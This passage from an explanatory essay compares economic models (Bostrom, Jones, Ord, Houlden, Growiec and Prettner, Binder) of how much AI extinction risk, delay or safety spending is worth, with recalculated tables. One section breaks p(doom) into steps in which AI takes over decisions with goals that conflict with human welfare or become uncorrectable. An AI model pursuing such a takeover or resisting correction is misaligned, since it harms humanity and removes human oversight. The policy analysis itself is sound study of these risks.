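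s(t) · e^(−xt) · {P · [(1 − w) · e^(−mt) + w] + w · F}

The part in square brackets allows for newborns, who replace the people who die during the wait but count only at w. When w is zero, this is the presentist's calculation, and when w is 1, the death rate drops out, as it does on the total view. With a 20% starting risk, 10% safety progress, a death rate of 0.77% and a background extinction risk of 0.1%, the best waits are:

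| Weight of a future person | 132 billion future people | 10^23 future people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 years | 9 years |
| One trillionth | 9 years | 25 years |
| 1% | 10 years | 29 years |
| 10% | 17 years | 29 years |
| Full | 29 years | 29 years |

If humanity's future is about a thousand years on Earth, giving future lives partial weight is a compromise. But if people might settle the galaxies, a weight of one trillionth already gives the future twelve times the weight of everyone alive, and a weight of 1% has the same effect as full equality. Anyone who wants the interests of living people to influence the decision would have to choose a weight below about one in ten trillion, and change it whenever astronomers revised their estimate of the number of stars.

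The same result holds for someone who is unsure which view is right. Suppose they think there is a 99% chance that only living people count and a 1% chance that everyone does, as the total view holds. If they multiply each view's probability by the number of lives it counts and add the results, the 1% chance has the same effect as giving future lives a 1% weight. Their best wait is 29 years, the same as if they were certain of the total view.

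The reader who called this a ghastly way to treat the living had a point about the reasoning, but people alive today lose less in practice than "rounding error" suggests, because they also benefit from a safer launch. In this example, waiting 29 years instead of nine reduces their expected gain by about 10%, or roughly 15% if the calculation includes a death rate that rises with age.

### Giving each view a share of the decision

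Bostrom told a critic that the restricted view might be "a caucus in a 'moral parliament'". A moral parliament is an imaginary assembly in which each moral view has delegates in proportion to how likely the decision-maker thinks it is to be right. The delegates then vote or bargain. A view with a 1% chance of being right gets 1% of the seats, whether it counts eight billion people or 10^23, so it can't win by multiplying the stakes. (One reader joked that a faction of Bostrom's own parliament appeared to have staged a coup.)

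Suppose presentists hold 60% of the seats and supporters of the total view hold 40%. In the example above, presentists want to wait nine years and supporters of the total view want to wait 29. Under simple majority rule, the presentists get everything they want. If the delegates instead weight each side's preferred wait by its share of the seats, they settle on 17 years. The presentists then lose 2–3% of the most they could have gained, and the others lose a little over 1%. If the future holds 10^23 people, that 1% is an astronomically large number of lives, so adding up lives across the two views rules out the compromise. The delegates can agree to it because they don't convert either side's losses into the other's units.

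A weakness of this method is that its outcome depends heavily on the voting rule, as the gap between nine and 17 years shows, and on how many seats each view gets. The critic who compared the restricted view to indifference about killing would give that view almost none. A parliament also limits the influence of large numbers even when they ought to matter, for instance if the total view is correct.

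Unlike any fixed set of weights, bargaining lets the two sides trade. Presentists object to a pause mainly because people die while they wait, whereas supporters of the total view care mainly about the risk at launch and lose almost nothing from a delay of a few decades. Both could therefore accept a longer pause combined with a large programme of research into ageing. When a reader proposed freezing the dying in the hope of reviving them later, Bostrom doubted that many people would sign up, but agreed that progress in longevity medicine would make it worth waiting longer for AI, even for people alive today.

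## Jones's 2024 model: how much extinction risk growth and longer lives would justify

Bostrom guesses at the quality ratio in his model, trying 1, 2 and 10 and leaving the reader to choose. The Stanford economist Charles Jones estimates the same quantity from evidence about how much money people give up to avoid a small chance of dying. His article *The AI Dilemma* (2024) asks how large an extinction risk would be worth accepting for much faster economic growth, longer lives or both. The working paper behind it, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), sets out two models. Both count everyone who will ever live, so they take the total view that Bostrom's 2026 paper leaves out.

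### 10% growth at a 1% yearly risk

In the first model, AI raises consumption per person by 10% a year for as long as people use it, compared with about 2% a year in the United States over the past 150 years. Each year of use carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. People choose how many years, T, to use it. To keep the mathematics simple, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once and that survivors stay at their new level of consumption forever. He calls his risk figures "completely made up" and uses them only to show how the tradeoff between growth and risk works.

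Expected welfare is

e^(−δT) · u(c₀e^(gT)) · N/ρ

Here δ is the yearly extinction risk, g is the growth rate, N is the population and ρ is the discount rate. Utility, u(c), measures how good a year of life is at consumption c. Being dead has a utility of zero.

The discount rate appears only in N/ρ, which multiplies everything else. Doubling it halves the value of the richer future, but it also halves what extinction would destroy, so the best T stays the same. People should stop using the AI when

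v(c) = g/δ

where v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Americans' willingness to pay for safety implies that a year of life is worth about $250,000 to them. They consume about $40,000 a year each, so v is about 6. Another year of AI then brings a gain worth 10% of consumption, while a 1% chance of losing something worth six times consumption costs only 6%. So it is worth starting. If the yearly risk were 2%, the cost would be 12%, and it would be best never to switch the AI on.

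As people get richer, they have more to lose and less use for extra money, so v rises. With a 1% risk, they should stop when it reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on the curvature of utility, which is how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Economists measure it with a risk-aversion coefficient, γ. If γ is 1, utility is logarithmic, and every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to the quality of life. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before. With today's consumption set to 1, the results are:

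| γ | Utility | Years of use | Consumption rises to | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 + ln c | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 7 − 1/c | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 6.5 − 1/(2c²) | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

The Green Book's formula also assumes log utility, because it sets μ to 1, where μ measures how fast extra money loses value as people get richer. That assumption is harmless in an appraisal of a railway, which changes people's incomes by a few per cent at most. But when consumption rises 55-fold, raising μ from 1 to 2 lowers the acceptable chance of extinction from one in three to one in 23.

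Even with log utility, a one-in-three risk of extinction is barely worth taking. Life becomes 10/6 times as good if humanity survives, but the risk of extinction cuts the gain in expected welfare to only 12%.

Attitudes would also differ by income within a population. Extending Jones's formula to other incomes, with γ at 2, implies that someone living on $20,000 a year should want 11 years of AI and accept an 11% risk, while anyone living on more than about $63,000 should want none. The formula doesn't work for much lower incomes, because it implies that a life on less than about $5,700 a year is worse than death, which many people living on less would dispute. Jones uses an American value of life, so his results are a poor guide to what the world's poor should accept.

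### When everyone can agree despite their discount rates

The discount rate cancels in far more cases than this one, as Ord shows in *Robust Longterm Comparisons* (2024). Suppose a technology would make every future year k times as good, and people have a chance s of surviving its introduction. If V is the value of the future without it, the gamble is worth s · k · V. That exceeds V whenever

s > 1/k

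V cancels out, so the result doesn't depend on anything used to calculate it. The result holds even if the discount rate changes over time, the population rises or falls, or other dangers threaten humanity later. It also holds whether welfare is added up across people or averaged. The main condition is that life improves by the same factor at every date and that the technology changes neither the size of the population nor the later risks.

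This is the same limit as in Bostrom's model, where a completely impatient person accepts any risk below 1 − 1/k. Someone who cares only about the present moment and someone who cares equally about every century can therefore agree on a launch that would make life better but not longer.

Ord finds it disconcerting that a technology that made life ten times as good would be worth a 90% chance of extinction. On Jones's evidence, though, wealth alone could not improve life that much. With γ at 2, utility is 6 today and can never exceed 7, so even infinite consumption would make life only 1.17 times as good. With γ at 3, the limit is 1.08 times. Log utility has no limit, but consumption would have to rise 400-fold to double the quality of life.

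Both of the bounded figures are below 1.23. In Bostrom's model, when safety improves by 10% a year, discounting delays the launch at ratios below 1.23 and hastens it at higher ones. To reach his ratios of 2 and 10, people would therefore have to gain something besides wealth, such as much better health, or utility would have to curve less than most macroeconomists assume.

### One launch and one risk

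Jones's second model is closer to a launch. People either adopt AI, with a single chance of immediate extinction, or never adopt it. If they don't, consumption keeps growing by 2% a year. The model gives a cutoff, the highest extinction risk at launch that is worth accepting:

cutoff = 1 − (welfare without AI)/(welfare after a successful launch)

The extreme case is a "singularity", in which a successful launch makes consumption infinite at once. With γ above 1, even this has a finite value, because utility has a ceiling. If AI doesn't affect death rates, the cutoff is

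1/(1 + (γ − 1)v) × 1/(1 + (γ − 1)g₀/R)

where g₀ is ordinary growth and R is the discount rate minus the rate of population growth. Population growth offsets discounting because, on the total view, a later year counts for more if more people are alive in it. Jones takes v as 6, and both g₀ and R as 2%. With γ at 2, the first fraction is 1/7 and the second is 1/2, which gives a cutoff of about 7.1%.

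The first fraction is the share of the best possible life that people lack today, since they have 6 out of a maximum of 7. The second is the share of that gap, after discounting, that ordinary growth would leave open. Because people would become rich without AI, only more slowly, infinite wealth would justify accepting little more than a one-in-fourteen chance of extinction.

These are the cutoffs for a range of cases. Where mortality halves, it falls from 1% a year to 0.5%, so life expectancy rises from 100 years to 200:

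| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

If γ is 1 or less, any chance of survival would justify a singularity. Jones finds that unappealing and treats it as a reason to prefer a higher γ. Growiec and Prettner (2025) come to a similar conclusion in *The Economics of p(doom)*. With what they consider realistic risk aversion, a planner who can't eliminate extinction risk may do best to forgo transformative AI, unless utility has no upper bound.

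The ceiling is open to question. *'The AI Dilemma'* (Tom Houlden, 2024), an EA Forum post that explains and extends Jones's article, relays an objection from the economist Philip Trammell. Unlimited money would have bought a worse life a thousand years ago than today, because there were no antibiotics or telephones to buy. If new products raise the ceiling, then a utility function fitted to today's products understates what AI could offer. If AI doubled the ceiling from 7 to 14, the cutoff for a singularity would rise from 7% to 54%. Nobody knows how to estimate such a change, and it can't be inferred from what Americans pay for safety.

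Halving mortality matters much more than increasing wealth because its value doesn't run into the same ceiling. Someone who already lives well gains little from more wealth but would gain a great deal from another century of life. Jones says that lower mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units", since the person dies in either case, whether from cancer or in an AI catastrophe.

That reasoning assumes that a 10% chance that everyone dies is as bad as the certain death of 10% of people. Jones acknowledges that many people consider the first much worse, and that agreeing with them would lower his cutoffs. A LessWrong reader made the same objection to Bostrom's model.

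### Discounting less, with two opposite results

Jones lowers R from 2% to 0.55%, which gives the future more weight. If a singularity brings wealth but doesn't lengthen lives, the cutoff at a γ of 2 then falls from 7.1% to 3.1%. The cutoff approaches zero as R does, so someone who hardly discounts at all should refuse almost any risk, even for infinite wealth.

Jones explains this by saying that an endless future is at stake. But that can't be the whole explanation, since an endless future is also at stake in Ord's cases, where the discount rate makes no difference. What matters is that people would get rich anyway. Without ordinary growth, the second fraction in the formula equals 1 and the cutoff is the same at every rate:

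| R | Cutoff with 2% ordinary growth | Cutoff with no ordinary growth |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10.2% | 14.3% |
| 2% | 7.1% | 14.3% |
| 0.55% | 3.1% | 14.3% |
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 14.3% |

After a century of 2% growth, people would be seven times as rich as today. With γ at 2, that would close 86% of the gap between today's lives and the best possible ones. The launch therefore mostly brings forward an improvement that was coming anyway. The gain from having it early lasts a century or two, a small part of the very long future that extinction would destroy.

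If the launch also halves mortality, the same change in discounting has the opposite effect, raising the cutoff from 30% to 91%. Taken at face value, this means that even with γ at 3, people should accept a nine-in-ten chance of extinction in exchange for wealth and a life expectancy of 200 years.

### Where the 91% comes from

The cause is the working paper's assumption that the number of births each year is a fixed percentage of the population. If fewer people die, the larger population has more children, and the difference in population size keeps widening. Cutting the annual mortality rate by half a percentage point therefore raises annual population growth by half a percentage point forever.

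On the total view, that lowers R by half a point as well. At Jones's usual rate, a successful launch takes R from 2% to 1.5%. The future's total weight is 1/R, so it goes from 50 years' worth of life to 67, a rise of a third. At the lower rate, the launch takes R from 0.55% to 0.05%, and the weight goes from 182 years' worth to 2,000. Leaving wealth out altogether, the cutoff is

1 − R(with AI)/R(without AI)

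which is 25% in the first case and 91% in the second. Almost the entire result comes from the additional people.

The exact figure has little meaning because it depends on how close R is to zero after the launch. Jones chose a rate that kept the total finite. If R were 0.6% without AI and 0.1% with it, the cutoff would be 84%, but with rates of 0.51% and 0.01%, it would be 98%. If R fell all the way to zero after the launch, the launch would be infinitely valuable and worth any risk short of certain extinction.

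That result doesn't require an unusually low discount rate either. Jones doesn't separate the birth rate from the discount rate, but at the world's present birth rate of about 1.6% a year, his "less discounting" case corresponds to a pure time preference of 1.15%, more than twice the British Treasury's. It also implies that the population grows by 1.1% a year forever after the launch. Half the discounted value of the launch comes more than 1,386 years later, by which time there would be about four million people for each one alive today.

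Houlden shows that population growth has the same effect in Jones's first model. Population growth of 1% a year while people used the AI would cancel a 1% yearly risk of extinction, so on the total view they would never have a reason to switch it off. They would keep using it even though they would almost certainly die out eventually, because the few cases in which they survived would contain so many people.

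Jones anticipates the objection about births with a second example. The same number of people are born every year, each lives a fixed number of years at a constant quality, and nobody discounts. Doubling the length of life then doubles the number of people alive at any time, and a utilitarian should accept an extinction risk of up to 50% for it. Jones concludes that the growing population isn't essential. The cutoff is still well above 30% without population growth, but with steady births it can't approach 100% unless lives become almost endless.

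### What changed in the later version

Later accounts of the model no longer arrive at 91%. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones summarizes the published article as finding that even people with a γ of 3 would accept an extinction risk of about 25% to halve mortality, and that this holds with a social discount rate of zero.

According to Houlden, the later model separates two rates that the working paper combined. The social discount rate determines how much weight later generations get compared with earlier ones, while the individual rate determines how much people discount the later years of their own lives. If each generation is the same size with AI as without it, and each gains the same proportion from living longer, the social rate cancels out for the reason Ord gives.

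What remains is the value of a single life. With a constant death rate m and an individual discount rate of 1%, a life of steady quality is worth 1/(1% + m) in present years. That is 50 years at today's mortality and 67 at half of it, so the cutoff from longer lives alone is 25%. It depends on how impatient people are about their own futures:

| Individual discount rate | Cutoff for halving mortality |
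|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| 1% | 25% |
| 3% | 12.5% |

Bostrom's now-or-never limit also falls as people discount their own later years more. Jones's second result therefore supports only the claim that a risky launch that would lengthen people's lives is more attractive to those who discount their later years less. It gives no reason to think that concern for future generations should make anyone accept a 91% risk.

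### If AI can come later

All these cutoffs compare launching AI with never having it, which few supporters of a pause want. Ord remarks that those most worried about extinction from AI usually argue for developing it more slowly and carefully. He compares the now-or-never question to buying water in a desert, where someone dying of thirst might sensibly pay a million dollars for a bottle, but not if a nearby shop sells one for a dollar.

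Jones names the same omission among his caveats. He says safety research might lower the risk, and that it could be best to delay until the risk can't fall any further. His calculations would apply only then. He adds that the models aren't meant to settle whether to shut AI down.

The working paper's model can show how much this omission matters. Suppose a successful launch brings infinite consumption and halves mortality, γ is 2, and people can either launch now or wait for a version that is perfectly safe. The table gives the highest risk worth accepting today. Apart from the first row, these are new calculations:

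| Alternative to launching now | Cutoff with R at 2% | Cutoff with R at 0.55% |
|---|---|---|
| Never launching | 30% | 91% |
| A safe launch in 50 years | 20% | 22% |
| A safe launch in 10 years | 6.3% | 4.9% |
| A safe launch in 1 year | 0.7% | 0.5% |

A planner who discounts little loses only about 5% of the launch's value by waiting ten years. Nearly all the additional people whose existence justified a 91% extinction risk would still be born after a later launch. Only extinction would prevent their births, so if the launch can be delayed, the same large future population becomes a reason for caution.

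For waits of less than about 40 years, a lower discount rate now reduces the cutoff even though the launch lengthens lives. For longer waits, a lower rate again raises the cutoff because of the working paper's assumption about births. Launching 50 years earlier would leave the population 28% larger in every later year, and someone who barely discounts gives that a lot of weight. With a steady number of births and no discounting, the cutoff against any safe later launch would be zero, because a delay of any fixed length is negligible next to an endless future.

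Waiting may not make AI perfectly safe. If a launch in ten years would still carry a 10% risk, people should launch now at any risk below about 14%, whichever of the two rates they use. That threshold is still far below 91% and less than half of 30%.

### Adding ordinary growth and safety progress

Houlden relaxes two assumptions of Jones's first model by letting consumption grow 2% a year when people aren't using AI and spreading the risk over the years of use. With 10% growth, a 1% yearly risk and nearly logarithmic utility, the best period of use drops from 37 years to 15. With γ at 2 or 3, it is best not to use the AI at all.

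Ordinary growth also brings the discount rate back into the answer. For log utility, the best number of years works out as

T = (1/g) · [(g − g₀)/δ − v − g₀/ρ]

With Jones's figures, that is 15 years at a discount rate of 4%, 10 years at 2% and none at 1%. People who discount the future less should take less risk to get rich sooner, for the same reason as in the second model.

Houlden then lets people pause before they start using AI. This version of the model assumes 30% annual growth under AI. In his slower case, the yearly risk of using it starts at 1% and falls by about 10% for each year of pausing, reaching 0.6% after five years and 0.27% after 13. He originally found such pauses worthwhile only for people whose utility curved gently. With a γ of 2 or 3, they were not worthwhile even at low discount rates. In August 2025 he added a correction explaining that his code had settled on local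 optima rather than the best solutions. With a new version of the code, pauses were optimal in cases where he had previously found none worthwhile.

Recalculating with γ at 2 supports the correction. The best pause is about five years at a discount rate of 4%, and about 14 years at 2%. After the 14-year pause, people use the AI for six years instead of two and a half, but the total chance of extinction still falls from 2.4% to 1.5%. The pause raises expected welfare by slightly less than 1%, compared with only 1.2% from using the AI without any pause. The gain from using the AI is this small because people gain little from extra wealth when γ is this high.

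Discounting therefore has its usual effect here, and a lower rate justifies a longer pause. But the pause is useful only because Houlden assumes it makes AI safer, and he stresses that it would have to come with investment in safety research. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, treats the size of this safety gain as the central uncertainty, since nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk. If it didn't reduce the risk at all, waiting would only postpone it, and the choice would again be the one Jones modelled, between taking the risk and giving up the technology.

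## What a generation that gave future people no weight would accept

Ignoring future generations does not seem to be enough to justify speed, although Bostrom's 2026 paper leaves them out and often favours an early launch. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that advanced AI is coming anyway and asks how much people should pay to make it less dangerous. He concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year would be worthwhile in most of the cases he considers, even if later generations count for nothing.

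Jones starts from what Americans already pay for safety. Federal agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million. At that price, avoiding a 1% chance of dying is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of GDP per head (about $85,000). Spread over twenty years, that is roughly 5% of GDP a year. He also points to Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP facing a mortality risk of about 0.3%, though he doesn't argue that this was the right amount.

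### The spending model

In the baseline, there is a 1% chance that AI kills everyone at the end of a ten-year period. Money can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, bringing the total down to 0.75%. If people spend a share s of GDP each year for T years, the remaining risk is

δ(s) = δ₀ · [(1 − φ) + φ · (1 − ξ)^(Ts)]

where δ₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the removable share and ξ is the fraction of the removable risk that one year's GDP would eliminate. People choose s to maximise

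u(1 − s) + (1 − δ(s)) · βV

The first term is the utility of what they have left to consume. V is the value of the rest of their own lives if they survive, and β discounts it by 1% a year for the ten-year wait. Jones takes V from the $10 million figure, which is about 180 years of consumption for an average American aged 40. By the end of the wait that person has 30 years left instead of 40, so V falls by a quarter. Discounting then reduces it to about 122 years of consumption.

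Spending should rise until the last dollar of lost consumption hurts as much as the extra safety helps, or u′(1 − s) = −δ′(s) · βV. The first dollar is worth spending if

−ln(1 − ξ) · T · W > 1, where W = φδ₀βV

W is what people would pay to get rid of all the removable risk, here 0.5% of 122, or about 0.6 years of income. The left side is 0.69 × 10 × 0.61 = 4.2, well above 1, and the best share of GDP to spend is 15.8% a year, which would cut the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Spending nothing is best if the product falls below 1, as it would if the risk were only 0.1% or if money were a fifth as effective.

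Because nobody knows these numbers, Jones also ran 10 million simulations, with the risk anywhere between 0 and 2% and wide ranges for everything else except the curvature of utility and the discount rate:

| Simulations | Average best share of GDP | Share in which spending nothing is best |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish, risk up to 2% | 8.1% | 33% |
| Modest altruism, risk up to 2% | 18.4% | 15% |
| Selfish, risk up to 10% | 20.7% | 13% |

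Modest altruism here means caring about one future generation as large as the present one. In the baseline, it raises the best share from 15.8% to 29.5%. Jones repeated the simulation results in slides from August 2025, and a Stanford article by Gilson (2026) still gives the average as slightly over 8%.

### Ten years of spending, one year of sacrifice

These percentages are too high, because the model counts the benefit of ten years of safety spending but only one year of lost consumption. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about 1.6 years of income. On Jones's figures, removing all of the removable risk is worth only 0.6 years of income, and this programme removes two-thirds of that risk.

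Counting the full cost multiplies u′(1 − s) by T, so T drops out of the condition for spending. In the baseline, the left side is then 0.42 instead of 4.2, and a selfish generation should spend nothing. The corrected figures below are new calculations that keep his other assumptions:

| Risk without spending | Best share of GDP, Jones's formula | Best share, full cost counted |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15.8% | none |
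| 2% | 23.2% | none |
| 5% | 33% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 40% | 15.8% |
| 20% | 46% | 23.2% |

Spending becomes worthwhile once the risk exceeds about 2.4%. Spending nothing would be best in more than three-quarters of the simulations with a risk of up to 2%, and in roughly half of those with a risk of up to 10%.

Self-interest can therefore still justify very heavy spending on safety, but only at higher risks than Jones's baseline. It is reasonable to consider such risks. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, and most of the examples from Bostrom's model start at 20% or more. At lower risks, the answer depends more on the weight given to future people. With a 1% risk and the full cost counted, adding Jones's one future generation raises the best share to spend on safety from zero to 4.9%. His simpler argument from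 the $10 million figure avoids the counting problem because it spreads the $100,000 over the whole period, but it assumes that the money would eliminate the risk.

A case for safety based on self-interest is useful in politics. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley object that the argument from future generations would require extreme sacrifices from people alive today, so democratic governments can't base policy on it. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more to prevent catastrophes.

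These calculations describe what is in the interest of a whole population acting together. One person who gave up a sixth of their income would gain almost no extra safety, and other countries' spending would protect a country that spent nothing. Jones sees the same problem among AI companies, each of which can reason that slowing down alone would change nothing.

### What people pay to avoid asteroids

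Judith Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, doubts that governments value avoiding extinction at $10 million per person. She compares it with asteroid defence, which also protects everyone at once. By her rough estimate, the United States spent at most $3 billion on a programme that halved the chance of an asteroid devastating the country, cutting the risk over ten years by about 1.2 in 100,000. In a population of 340 million, that prevents about 4,000 expected deaths at roughly $750,000 each. Jones's comparable figure is $7.5 million.

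Perhaps people consider extinction less bad than the sum of the individual deaths, or perhaps they have trouble judging very small probabilities. But the $750,000 is the maximum they would pay only if, as Chevalier assumes, another billion dollars would have bought as much safety as the last. Once a space agency can find an asteroid and deflect it, further spending may achieve little, and a low cost per life then means only that the programme was good value. Her evidence of free-riding is stronger, since all countries benefit from asteroid defence but hardly any outside the United States and Europe spend anything significant on it.

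### Building transformative AI or doing without it

Jones's spending model takes the arrival of AI for granted. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner also ask whether to build it at all. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity, and they break it into four steps:

- transformative AI, which does every economically valuable task better than people, arrives (p₁);
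- it takes over the main decisions from people (p₂);
- its goals conflict with human welfare from the start (p₃);
- its goals are good at first, but nobody can correct them when circumstances change (p₄).

Disaster can come by either of the last two steps, so

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If every step has a 50% chance, p(doom) is 19%. If AI never takes over, people face no extinction risk from it in this model, but their slower decisions hold back growth. The best outcome is a takeover by AI whose goals are good and stay correctable, after which consumption grows by perhaps 20–30% a year.

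The authors imagine a planner who adds up humanity's welfare over time, discounting later years. Without transformative AI, consumption grows by 1.75% a year, which gives a total of W₀. With a successful takeover, the total is W_A. If failure means immediate extinction, the highest risk worth accepting is 1 − W₀/W_A. For 30% growth, their results are as follows, where γ is again the curvature of utility:

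| Discount rate | γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 88% | 0.08% | 0.0002% |
| 1% | 69% | 0.22% | 0.0007% |
| 3% | 45% | 0.28% | 0.0012% |
| 5% | 34% | 0.28% | 0.0013% |

Growiec and Prettner consider 1.5 realistic, so their headline figure is 0.28%. (One passage of the paper gives 0.0028%, an error in converting the decimal to a percentage.) They write that more patient people would accept a higher risk, but in their results this is true only when γ is 1 or less. At higher values, more patient people mostly accept a lower risk because they would get rich anyway, as in Jones's 2024 model.

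This planner counts welfare at every future date, but the same table also applies to people who care only about those alive today. If 2.5% of them die each year, as Bostrom assumes, and they discount their own later years at 0.5%, they give a future year of welfare the same weight as a planner who discounts at 3%. If they discount those years at 2.5% instead, the 5% row applies. With γ at 1.5, the tolerated risk is 0.28% in both rows, so leaving out future generations barely makes a gamble on faster growth more attractive.

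### How much better life could get

The lowest figures in that table come from assuming that life is already almost as good as it can be. Utility in this model is zero at a subsistence level of consumption and, when γ is above 1, can't rise beyond a ceiling. The paper doesn't state how far above subsistence people are today, but its results imply that they consume about 47,000 times that level. For an average American, subsistence would then be little more than a dollar a year. With γ at 2, life today is already 99.998% as good as it can be, which leaves AI almost no room to improve it.

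That also implies an enormous value of life. Jones's 2024 evidence put a year of life at about six years of consumption. Refitting the model to that figure, with a 3% discount rate and 30% growth, gives much higher tolerated risks:

| γ | Implied value of a year of life, in years of consumption | Tolerated risk | Tolerated risk if a year is worth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 430 | 0.28% | 16% |
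| 2 | 47,000 | 0.0012% | 7.8% |

The refitted figures are new calculations. They still show that stronger curvature makes people more cautious, as the paper argues, but they don't support its conclusion that a realistically cautious planner would want AI to be almost completely safe.

The same problem affects the results for delayed extinction. Growiec and Prettner find that if AI were certain to kill everyone eventually, their planner would build it only if extinction was at least 196 years away, with γ at 1.5 and a 3% discount rate. Refitting lowers this to about 63 years. Discounting has a more predictable effect here because the benefits come before the disaster. In the paper's own figures, the required time is 118 years at a 5% rate and 3,567 years at 0.2%.

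The estimates of what the planner would give up for safety are more reliable, because they use a γ of 1, where the implied value of life is closer to the evidence. To avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever. Refitting lowers this only to 80%. The sacrifice seems less extreme given that consumption is growing by 30% a year, so someone who gives up 87.5% of it is back at today's standard of living in seven years.

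Growiec and Prettner also worry that the heads of AI companies and political leaders who make the decision may be far less cautious than the people they expose to the risk. Even in the refitted model, lowering γ from 1.5 to 1 raises the tolerated risk from 16% to 59%, so a few unusually bold people could sincerely favour a launch that most of the population would reject.

### Why the same people might accept 97%

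Neither Jones's spending model nor Growiec and Prettner's contradicts Bostrom's 97% limit for launching now or never, because the three models are about different gains and different choices:

| | Bostrom, now or never | Jones's spending model | Growiec and Prettner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in lifespan | From 40 years to 1,400 | None | None |
| Diminishing returns | None, each year counts equally | To consumption | To consumption |
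| Choice | Launch now or never | How much to spend on safety | Build or not, or pay to remove the risk |

The gain in lifespan makes the largest difference, as it did in Jones's 2024 model, at least if the thousandth year of life matters as much as the first.

People who would accept a high risk may still be willing to pay a lot for safety. With 1,400 years at stake, each percentage point of extinction risk takes 14 years of expected life from the average person. Suppose each of those years is worth 4.5 years of consumption, the figure implied by Jones's baseline. Counting the full loss, the same people who would take a 97% risk rather than never launch should then spend 32% of GDP a year for ten years to reduce a risk of just 1%. The more people stand to gain, the more danger they will accept if they have no alternative, and the more they will pay to reduce it if they can. But if they discount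 their own later years at 3%, they should again spend nothing to reduce a 1% risk.

Waiting is another way to reduce the risk. In the refitted version of Growiec and Prettner's model, with a 3% discount rate, people with a γ of 1 should accept a delay of up to six years to remove a 10% extinction risk. With a γ of 1.5 they should accept up to 26 years, and with a γ of 2 they would rather do without the technology than take the risk. All of them would lose much less by waiting than someone who expected the launch to save them from dying of old age.

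In practice, spending on safety and delaying AI are hard to separate. Danial Lashkari notes in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* that most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how AI develops. For example, a rule that requires months of testing before a release is partly a safety expense and partly a pause. A generation that counted only itself would have to weigh the money, the lost growth and the deaths during the delay together, and none of these three models includes them all.

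## Extinction risk from other causes as a discount rate

Someone who gives every future life full weight, with no pure time preference, can still have a reason to accelerate advanced AI. In each year without it, a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could end humanity, and a safe launch might remove those dangers.

### How long to wait in a dangerous world

Damon Binder set out a simple model of this trade-off on the EA Forum in 2021. Humanity gets a long future only if it survives both the wait and the launch. If x is the background extinction risk and p(t) is the extinction risk at launch after t years, the chance of surviving both is

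e^(−xt) · (1 − p(t))

Binder looks for the date that makes this chance as high as possible. He ignores everything else, including ordinary deaths and the quality of life during the wait. Waiting helps as long as the chance of surviving the launch rises by a larger proportion each year than x, which is the break-even rule with the discount rate and the death rate set to zero. If p shrinks at a continuous rate r, the time to launch is when

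p = x/(x + r)

With a starting risk of 20% and safety progress of 10% a year, this gives:

| Background extinction risk a year | Launch once risk falls to | Best wait | Chance of surviving both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.09% | 51 years | 99% |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 29 years | 96% |
| 1% | 8.7% | 8 years | 84% |
| 3% | 22% | none | 80% |

If other causes carry a 0.1% annual risk of extinction, waiting 29 years to launch advanced AI raises humanity's chance of survival from 80% to 96%. If the annual risk is 1%, the same wait would lower that chance to 74%.

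If some background risk of extinction is permanent, humanity should launch eventually, however dangerous the AI is, because otherwise humanity is certain to die out. The same reasoning limits how long to wait, even if nobody knows how fast safety will improve. An immediate launch offers an 80% chance of survival, so a wait that carries a 20% risk of extinction from other causes can't be worthwhile, even if the AI ends up perfectly safe. The risk reaches 20% after 223 years if the background risk is 0.1% a year, and after 22 years if it is 1%.

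Binder assumes that a successful launch removes all the other dangers. If it only lowers the background risk from x to x₁, and every year that humanity survives counts equally, the time to launch is when

p = (x − x₁)/(x + r)

This extension is new, though it has the same form as Bostrom's formula for individual deaths. If AI halves a background risk of 1%, people should wait until the launch risk falls to 4.3%, which takes 14 to 15 years instead of eight. If AI did nothing to prevent wars or pandemics, the background risk would give people no reason to launch it sooner.

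A government may face a higher background risk than humanity does, since a nuclear war could destroy a country without killing everyone. Binder suggests that such a government might treat x as closer to 1%, and so accept a launch risk of almost 9% when 1% would be right for humanity. He worries that publishing a new safety technique could backfire by making the AI just safe enough for that government to launch. But if the risk was falling anyway, the government would have launched a few years later at about the same risk. Publishing the technique makes things worse only if something, such as a treaty, would have stopped the government in the meantime.

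### AI compared with everything else

Whether 0.1% or 1% is closer to the truth changes the result by two decades, so the size of the other dangers matters. McAleese (2022) compares them with the danger from AI in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, taking most of his figures from Ord's *The Precipice*. He separates dangers that build up year by year from one-off dangers that come with a new technology.

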